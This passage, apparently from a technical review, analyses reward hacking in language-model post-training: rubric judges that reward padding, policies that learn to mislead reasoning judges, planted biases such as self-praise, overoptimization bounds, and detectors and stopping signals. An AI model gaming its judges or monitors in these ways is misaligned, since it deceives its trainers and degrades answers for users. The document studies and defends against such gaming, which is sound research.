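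The judges accepted partial matches even though the prompt told them to accept a criterion only if an answer met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges, across subjects and throughout training. A model trained against the strong judge would therefore have fewer errors to exploit, but they would be of the same kinds.

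Some of these errors start with how a criterion is written, so *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead drops a random subset of criteria at each step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge with known, deliberately added biases.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

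Mahmoud and colleagues compared two quite different judges, so their results don't show which property of the strong one helped. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied the judge's size and reasoning separately, using general instructions instead of medical or science questions. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, and then used these smaller models as judges in GRPO.

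Among judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave a score without first reasoning, larger ones delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak in quality. But by the end of training every policy showed severe reward hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

Adding rubrics did not stop the policies from learning to earn high rewards from the judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both while learning to judge and while supplying rewards. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and raised an untrained version's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. A validation study would have counted the rubrics as an improvement, but it would not have predicted that the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B would still fall.

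Judges that reasoned before scoring could still be misled. Policies trained with them earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well as from the training judge. But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to those of a Gemini model about 90% of the time on a separate creative-writing benchmark.

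GPT-OSS-120B, the model that the policy misled, was also the strong training judge in the medical and science experiments. Those runs showed no comparable collapse, but they ended before step 500. In the experiments with reasoning judges, scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The set-ups differ too much to compare steps directly, but stable results over a few hundred steps don't guarantee stable results in a longer run. A high score from a stronger, independent judge is also weaker evidence than it looks if nobody reads the answers.

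### When the rubric rewards worse answers

The rubric may reward the wrong answer even if the judge makes no mistakes. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model from the strong-judge medical run with the starting model on 500 questions. The panel judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On the 432 questions where both methods produced a majority winner, the winners matched only 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from coin flips.

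When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They covered more of what the questions called for, but also contained more padding and more false claims. This pattern held for all three panel members.

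The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, however, because their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. It also tied the correctness rating to the number of errors, not their share, so a longer answer could get a lower rating even if its claims were equally reliable. If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors, which the prompt describes as a 5, while one with 40 claims has four, which it describes as a 3. Counting errors makes sense for medical advice, where any false claim could do harm, but another prompt might have produced a narrower win for the starting model.

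A stronger training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the best case, the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against its starting point.

### Why the rubrics may favour padding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focus heavily on what an answer should include, with very little on what it should avoid. They had a language model classify the nearly 13,000 criteria for the 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for mistakes or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The rest fit neither description. The table shows how much of each type the panel judged the answers to satisfy before and after training.

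| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight (%) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| A style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

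Satisfaction of the criteria for things to include rose by 14.9 points overall, and satisfaction of those for things to avoid fell by 2.0. Multiplying by the weights gives the effect on the reward:

gain from including more: 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points

loss from avoiding less: 0.086 × 2.0 = 0.2 points

With these weights, a model can add a lot of questionable material before the penalties outweigh the credit. A more balanced rubric is hard to write because the list of facts a good answer needs is fairly short, while an answer can be misleading or irrelevant in countless ways.

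Answers can satisfy a criterion without serving its purpose. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met more than doubled, yet the safety rating fell slightly. Where the rubric asks for a disclaimer, a standard line about seeing a doctor earns the credit even if the rest of the advice is unsound.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For each question, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from eight stages of training. Answers that satisfied more of the criteria for things to include tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), though false claims did not make up a larger share of the total. Satisfying the criteria for things to avoid had almost no correlation with length. But length and coverage both grew during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train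 a model on reweighted rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly, and they ran each configuration only once.

They also repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is on things to avoid. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and they say the smaller drop is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model was trained on the original rubrics, and the judges giving these ratings did not see HealthBench's, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller drop. The different questions are a more likely cause.

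The medical experiment by Ryu and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to a causal test, because answers improved greatly when the researchers added a precision term to a reward for coverage. This supports the view that a missing penalty was the problem, at least for that reward. Rubrics can also include penalties. Shao and colleagues have a model add negative criteria during training, for example against copying passages word for word to raise citation precision.

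### Reward models trained on retrieved passages

Instead of writing a rubric, a developer can also train a reward model on pairs of better and worse answers. Most such models learn from general conversations, where answers seldom depend on a set of passages. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) built 4,000 training pairs specifically for RAG. The preferred response addressed the question and agreed with the passages when they contained the answer, and said that it could not answer when essential passages were missing.

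The table compares their largest model, with 24 billion parameters, to the best general reward model they tested, which was trained on 80,000 pairs. ContextualJudgeBench and RAG-RewardBench are collections of answer pairs. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which a model gave the better answer the higher score, and guessing would give 50%.

| Test | General model (%) | RAGferee model (%) |
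|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench, all pairs | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| ContextualJudgeBench, questions the passages can't answer | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| RAG-RewardBench | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| RAG-RewardBench, passages removed | 70.0 | 67.9 |

The general model preferred an unsupported answer to a justified refusal about 77% of the time, so using it as a reward would tend to teach a RAG system to guess. The RAGferee model usually preferred the refusal. Versions of it trained without the passages scored only 52 to 57% on ContextualJudgeBench.

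RAG-RewardBench gave the opposite result. Coman and colleagues argue that this benchmark mostly measures general answer quality, because the general model lost only about 4 points when they removed the passages. That is plausible, but the RAGferee models may also have learned a narrow idea of quality. On ContextualJudgeBench, too, they were no better than the general model at recognising the more complete of two answers. Coman and colleagues used a language model to label the training answers and did not check its labels against human judgements. They also left open how well their models would work as rewards.

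A reward model can also learn to judge answers by length, even from correctly labelled pairs, because a justified refusal is usually shorter than an invented answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, which used questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Training on their original legal pairs raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When they rewrote answers so that length no longer predicted which one was preferred, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and adding general RAG pairs raised it to 84.9%. They too measured only how well the models chose between existing answers, not whether using the models as a reward signal improves new ones.

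In *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 35,000 pairs of answers for unsupported content, completeness, wordiness and use of sources, giving the most weight to the first two. People agreed with its preferences on 81% of 300 pairs. A reward model trained on these labels chose the preferred answer 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model. Because o3-mini had also labelled the test pairs, the 84.3% measures how well the reward model learned o3-mini's preferences, including any mistakes.

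Zhang and colleagues then sampled 16 answers to each of 3,000 prompts, picked the ones the reward model scored highest and trained Mistral-7B to imitate them. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Task | Reward model (%) | o3-mini (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from web pages | 64.2 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| Restaurant descriptions from structured data | 77.8 | 80.2 | 70.0 |
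| News summaries | 65.6 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Average | 69.2 | 68.4 | 66.0 |

People preferred the trained model about as often as the automatic evaluators did, so most of the measured improvement seems real. Their preference rates differed most on restaurant descriptions, where the automatic scores rose most, but people compared only 50 pairs per task, too few to tell whether those scores were inflated. The optimisation was also mild, because Zhang and colleagues ran a single round of selection and imitation, without the repeated sampling and updating that let a GRPO policy build on a reward model's errors.

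## How much optimisation can an imperfect score bear?

Most of the experiments so far compare a model before and after training. During training, quality often rises before it falls. In the medical run with the weak rubric judge, for example, the panel's score peaked and then slipped while the judge's score kept rising. A developer cannot find such a peak from the score being optimised alone, but several theoretical results show how far they can safely optimise it if they know something about its errors.

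### Rise, peak and fall

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true performance changes as a model is optimised further against an imperfect score, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller models.

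Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the true gain well:

best-of-n sampling: true gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the measured curve, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the score's errors then reduce it.

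For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d, the square root of the divergence, equals α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
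| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at 16 samples loses only a tenth of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. If α is 0.45 and β is 0.15, the peak is at a d of about 7.4, where the divergence is 55 and the gain is 1.1. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A divergence limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

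Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data for the reward model also helped. The size of the policy had little effect on where quality peaked, which was at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

These curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can look different. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the true score from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole. The large reward model that stood in for people was also flawed, since it rated the pothole above the sponge.

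Later work found that a fall in quality is common but not inevitable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports thousands of experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for a goal. The experiments paired each true reward with proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. Quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and less often when the proxy was close to the true reward.

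The smooth formulas may also not hold for policies that learn to mislead their judge, as the policy trained against reasoning judges in the previous section did.

### When a KL penalty fails

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, but in the 2022 experiments it only made training stop sooner. At any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

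Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail more completely if the score has heavy-tailed errors. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its true quality barely changes.

Such a policy almost always behaves normally but occasionally gives an answer with a very large error in its favour. Take the power law from the second section, in which the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5. Suppose the policy raises the share of answers with errors above some threshold t to 1/t and leaves everything else in proportion.

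| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.46 | 0.253 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.65 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.66 | 0.009 |

The rise in score stays almost the same while the divergence needed to achieve it falls towards zero. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variance, any policy would need a divergence of at least 0.6 to raise the score by 1.65.

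The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence then allows only a small rise in score. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit, though independence is doubtful in practice.

The theorem for heavy tails shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that would get an extreme score from Starling, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. The best they found was so improbable that a policy using it for 1% of its answers would have a divergence of about 13, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, so this reward model did not have the weakness, at least among the sequences they searched.

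A bounded reward such as faithfulness also rules out this kind of failure, because no single answer can score high enough to offset thousands of ordinary ones. If quality is measured from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that average quality cannot move by more than √(KL/2) in either direction. A KL divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most 0.1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality to cap the gains from best-of-n.

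At a KL divergence of 2, which best-of-n reaches with 20 samples, the bound is 1, the whole scale. So a tight KL limit protects quality mostly by preventing change, while a looser one allows shortcuts such as refusals, which more than doubled under the KL penalty in the copying experiments.

### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove a bound that, unlike a KL penalty, depends on how good a proxy the score is. The bound builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, but the paper calls their base policy the reference policy.

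The theorem standardises both rewards on that reference policy, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. Let r be their correlation on the reference policy's behaviour, and let g be the average standardised score of the new policy, in other words its proxy gain. Then

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The true gain is also in standard deviations. The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀:

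χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1, summed over all answers y

This version covers answers to one question. The general theorem uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The new policy must never do anything that the reference policy could not do, because the correlation contains no information about such behaviour. Leaving out g² gives a simpler but weaker bound, in which r × g must exceed √(1 − r²) × √χ².

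With a correlation of 0.8, the bound becomes

true gain ≥ 0.8g − 0.6√(χ² − g²)

It is positive when 0.64g² > 0.36(χ² − g²), which simplifies to g > 0.6√χ². For any r, the condition is g > √(1 − r²) × √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed training objective, the proxy gain minus a χ² penalty, turns positive at the same point.

The ratio g/√χ² is the correlation, over the reference policy's answers, between an answer's score and the factor by which training changed its probability. The ratio is near 1 when training shifts probability steadily towards better-scoring answers. It is low when training puts most of the probability on a few top-scoring answers, because the policy then moves far from the reference policy for a modest gain in score.

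The 1,000 answers from the second section, ten of which exploited a fault in the checker, are a good test of the theorem. The correlation there was 0.83, so the ratio has to exceed 0.56. Keeping the top 340 answers gives a ratio of 0.87, and the theorem guarantees a mean quality of at least 0.70; the actual figure was 0.78. Keeping only the top ten gives a ratio of 0.24, and the guaranteed mean quality falls to 0, which was their actual mean quality. Nobody could therefore prove a better bound from the same information.

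Chi-squared divergence grows much more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. If training raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one half, the KL divergence is 6.2, well within the range of ordinary training runs. The square root of χ² is 500, so with r at 0.8 the score would have to rise by 300 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement.

This sensitivity also limits how useful the guarantee is. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so for the guarantee to hold, the proxy gain must exceed 4.4 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 4, and 89 at a divergence of 10. The bound can certify mild optimisation, but not a long GRPO run that moves the model far from its starting point. Such a run may still improve quality, but the correlation measured at the start isn't enough to prove it.

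Liu and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the bound. In their language-model test, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. Their method raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.32. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues reached 16.51, but the new method did better under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation.

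The method also depends on choosing a sensible r. In the traffic simulation, where higher scores are better, the reference policy scored −1,004. Training raised the score to −750 with r set to 0.3, but lowered it to −1,337 with r set to 0.9. An r of 0.1 should have been the most cautious choice, yet the score fell to −1,428, so training evidently does not always achieve what the theorem guarantees. One difficulty is that the researchers had to estimate the divergence with a separate neural network.

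### Choosing n

The bound is easiest to apply to best-of-n, because χ² depends only on n and equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores. The last column also assumes that quality and score are jointly normal, as in the benign case in the second section.

| Answers sampled | Proxy gain g | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if everything is normal |
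|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 21 | 1.89 | 3.12 | 0.02 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | −1.93 | 2.01 |

The guarantee is strongest at about five samples and disappears after 21. In the normal case, quality keeps improving over the whole range. The difference between the last two columns is the value of knowing what the errors look like, which a developer cannot learn from a correlation alone.

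The relevant correlation is across answers to the same question. The TREC comparison in the first section found a within-question τ of 0.490. If the scores are jointly normal, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70, which would reduce the limit from 21 samples to 11. Those answers came from many different systems, so the correlation could be even lower for repeated samples from one model.

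Aminian and colleagues study a softer form of selection, in which the system draws an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(b × score), instead of always returning the top-scored one. If three answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and b is 10, the system returns them 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. Very large values of b reproduce ordinary best-of-n. In their analysis and experiments, softer selection reduced over-optimisation, especially when the proxy was poor. It also gives up some of the benefit when the proxy is good.

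In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose between bold and cautious selection for each question, based on how many sampled answers score close to the maximum. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if many do, though Kwa and colleagues use the term differently. In the *Best-of-Tails* model, scores lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter κ sets the share that are close to the maximum. Raising κ from 0.5 to 2 increases the share of answers scoring above 0.9 from 1% to 32%, and the average score from 0.33 to 0.67.

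When high scores are rare, the method selects almost as aggressively as best-of-n, because there is a lot to gain. When they are common, it selects less aggressively, because harder selection can add little to the score but still favours answers that the metric overrates. Hsu and colleagues report that the method outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

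Faithfulness scores often need to be optimised cautiously, because many models score close to the maximum before any optimisation. If eight of 16 sampled answers have a perfect score, the metric can't identify the best of them, and sampling more answers mainly creates more opportunities for checker errors.

### Errors that do no harm

The correlation bound assumes the worst about where errors fall. In training, their effect depends on which answers the model already tends to give. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

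π(y) × [reward(y) − average reward]

Training makes an answer more likely only if its reward is above the current average, and the increase is proportional to how often the model already gives that answer.

Some errors are therefore nearly harmless. If a checker gives a bad answer 0.2 when it deserves 0, and the average score is 0.6, training still makes that answer less likely. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives are usually harmless too, but they may begin to matter if training runs long enough. In the proof, the probability below which such errors remain harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The ten faulty answers in the second section, for example, were rare at first but dominated the output under the optimal policy.

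Other errors in the reward can even help training. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each answer under an accurate reward and under one that wrongly scores the mediocre answer zero.

| Answer | Probability | Accurate reward | Push | Reward with error | Push |
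|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.007 | 1.0 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.5 | +0.120 | 0.0 | −0.005 |
| Worthless | 0.49 | 0.0 | −0.127 | 0.0 | −0.005 |

With the accurate reward, the mediocre answer gets 16 times as strong a push as the excellent one because it is more common. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. With the erroneous reward, only the excellent answer gains. Partial credit can do harm for the same reason if the model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

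This effect may partly explain the success of the copy test in Authored-Sentence Credit, because denying credit for copied sentences, even when the sources support them, keeps the model from converging on easy, mediocre answers. This is an inference, since Shang and colleagues did not study faithfulness rewards.

Errors do the most damage when they overrate answers that the model gives often. Even a mediocre score may be enough to draw the model towards an overrated answer and slow its progress. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to build measures of reward model quality that count only harmful errors. These measures usually predicted a model's performance after training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory covers a single question and assumes exact gradients, whereas GRPO estimates its updates from a handful of samples.

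### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that guarantees true quality never falls. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is then a direction in that space, and its average increases as the policy moves in that direction. If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is small, following the proxy at first improves both.

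Eventually the policy runs into a boundary, because no action can have a probability below zero. It then has to slide along the boundary, at an angle to the proxy's direction. Once that angle and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, some true reward consistent with θ would get worse. This leads to the rule: stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible slope

When θ is 37 degrees, cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6, so training should stop once each unit of movement produces less than 60% of the steepest possible gain. The correlation bound for r = 0.8 has the same threshold of 0.6 for a similar reason, although the two use different measures of distance.

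In the group's experiments, the rule prevented every fall in quality. But it stops optimisation as soon as any of the possible true rewards would decline, even if most would still improve. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule also offers no protection if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed. Language models present a more basic obstacle, because the space has a coordinate for every possible answer and nobody can compute a distance in it exactly.

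### Which quantities need the true reward?

A developer can calculate some of the inputs to these results from the score and the model alone, but the others require someone to judge real answers.

| Quantity | Needs judgements of true quality? | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain g | No | Score answers from both models |
| KL divergence | No | Compare the two models' probabilities for sampled answers |
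| χ² | No | Exact for best-of-n; unreliable after training, when rare answers with extreme probability ratios dominate |
| Share of scores near the maximum | No | Score several answers to each question |
| Correlation r or angle θ | Yes | Judge a sample of the starting model's answers |
| Tail of the errors | Yes | Judge many answers, especially the highest-scoring ones |
| Coefficients α and β | Yes | Judge answers at several levels of optimisation |

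Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by judging a sample of answers and computing a confidence interval with Fisher's transformation. If 50 answers give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.88. With 200 answers, it narrows to between 0.74 and 0.84. A cautious developer would use the lower end, since a smaller r gives a smaller guarantee whenever the proxy gain is positive. In the best-of-n example, an r of 0.67 lowers the limit from 21 samples to 10.

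Such an interval can still be badly wrong if the score has rare, large faults. In the example with 1,000 answers, a random sample of 50 could easily miss all ten faulty ones. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, and the bound would appear to permit unlimited optimisation. Judging the top-scoring answers as well would expose the fault, but only if the starting model produces such answers often enough to be found.

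## How can trainers detect and slow the exploitation of a score?

A scoring fault too rare to appear in a validation sample becomes easier to find once training has made it common. By then the model has already learned to exploit it, so trainers need to detect exploitation early or make it harder to learn. Researchers have tested ways of doing both, mostly with rubric rewards.

### Planting a known bias

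In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of each answer or which of the judge's biases the model is exploiting. Wang and colleagues got around this with CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a bias to the judge themselves. One judge scores an answer against its rubric. A second looks only for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and returns b = 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the combined score:

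biased reward = clean reward + α × b

The main experiments set α to 0.5, so an answer that praises itself and has a clean reward of 0.5 earns 1.0, more than one that doesn't praise itself and has a clean reward of 0.8. CHERRL records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when the biased reward keeps rising without the clean one. The clean reward still comes from a language model, so it is only a proxy for true quality.

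Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They planted four biases, one at a time, for each dataset: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part layout. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings.

They dated the onset of hacking to when two conditions were met together. The average gap between the biased and clean rewards had to reach about 0.1, meaning a fifth of all answers were earning the bonus, and the shortcut had to appear in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

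| Question set | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and 0.53 means the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half as high as in a poor one. On both question sets, the model found a bias sooner if the feature was more common in good answers, probably because training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it.

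*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a toy policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait correlated with quality still spread, and a negatively correlated one became rarer. A trait cannot spread if no sampled action displays it. That may explain the two CHERRL settings without hacking, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the planted features were too rare for the model to discover. Six onsets are not much evidence, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed α to 0.3 and 1.0.

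Once hacking began, it spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the three-part layout. The layout also spread most slowly in training. Its share of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

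The hacking made the model perform worse. Training on the clean reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark could miss such a decline. Self-praise training on VerInstruct lowered the score on a separate instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the same model scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5.

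### Reading the training logs

CHERRL also provides known onsets of exploitation for testing detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a run's logs, which include the questions, rubrics, answers and combined scores but not the separate clean and biased rewards. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, measures how common the shortcut is at various steps and narrows down when the exploitation began.

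The better of two versions placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. In the sixth it was 82 steps late, but the three-part layout had spread so gradually in that run that the reference was uncertain by 142 steps. This version's errors across the six runs totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same language model. A warm closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer, and the problem is visible only when the phrase starts to appear throughout the answers. A simpler monitor, which judged answers from 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing the steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

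The agent worked from complete logs after training had ended, so these results don't show how early it could warn a trainer during a run. All six runs contained hacking, so the results also don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas an ordinary judge may have several that overlap.

Trainers can also plant canary cases, which are test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends them, drawing on experience with programs that rewrite prompts automatically, without reinforcement learning. One such program was supposed to improve a judge's instructions but instead replaced the entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped returning ratings, so the software recorded its default of 3 out of 5 every time. The measured error fell from 0.96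 to 0.92, because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings had been.

Trainers of a RAG system scored on nugget recall could add an invented fact to the list of nuggets as a canary. If a report gets credit for that fact, the system may have seen the list, or the judge may be too lenient.

### A stopping signal from the model itself

Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. They also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It compares what the model writes from the question alone with what it would write if it could see the rubric.

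The trainer puts the rubric in the model's prompt and samples ten answers to each of 300 questions. The model then calculates the probability of each answer twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. With log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of an answer, and then over all answers,

gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the answers were sampled with the rubric in the prompt. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it (e^−0.3). If training narrows the gap to −0.1, that figure rises to about 90%. The model then writes much of what the rubric requires even when the rubric is not in the prompt.

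The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 in each of the four medical and science runs. Two quantities that both rise early in training would correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, so trainers watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

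A difference of 100 steps is large in runs of fewer than 500 steps, but it may have little effect on the panel's score, which levelled off after its early gains in the weak-judge runs. The signal also worked for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that changes in answer length did not explain the signal.

The main weakness is that the panel used the same rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Trainers can therefore use the gap to detect that a model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for, but not that the rubric rewards padding. Measuring the gap also requires written criteria. A team that trains on faithfulness could tell the model in the prompt to use only supported statements, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

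### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tries to slow exploitation by randomly leaving out some of each question's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. If a model learns a template that satisfies "well-organized", the template earns credit only on the steps that include this criterion. The judge scores all answers in a GRPO group against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

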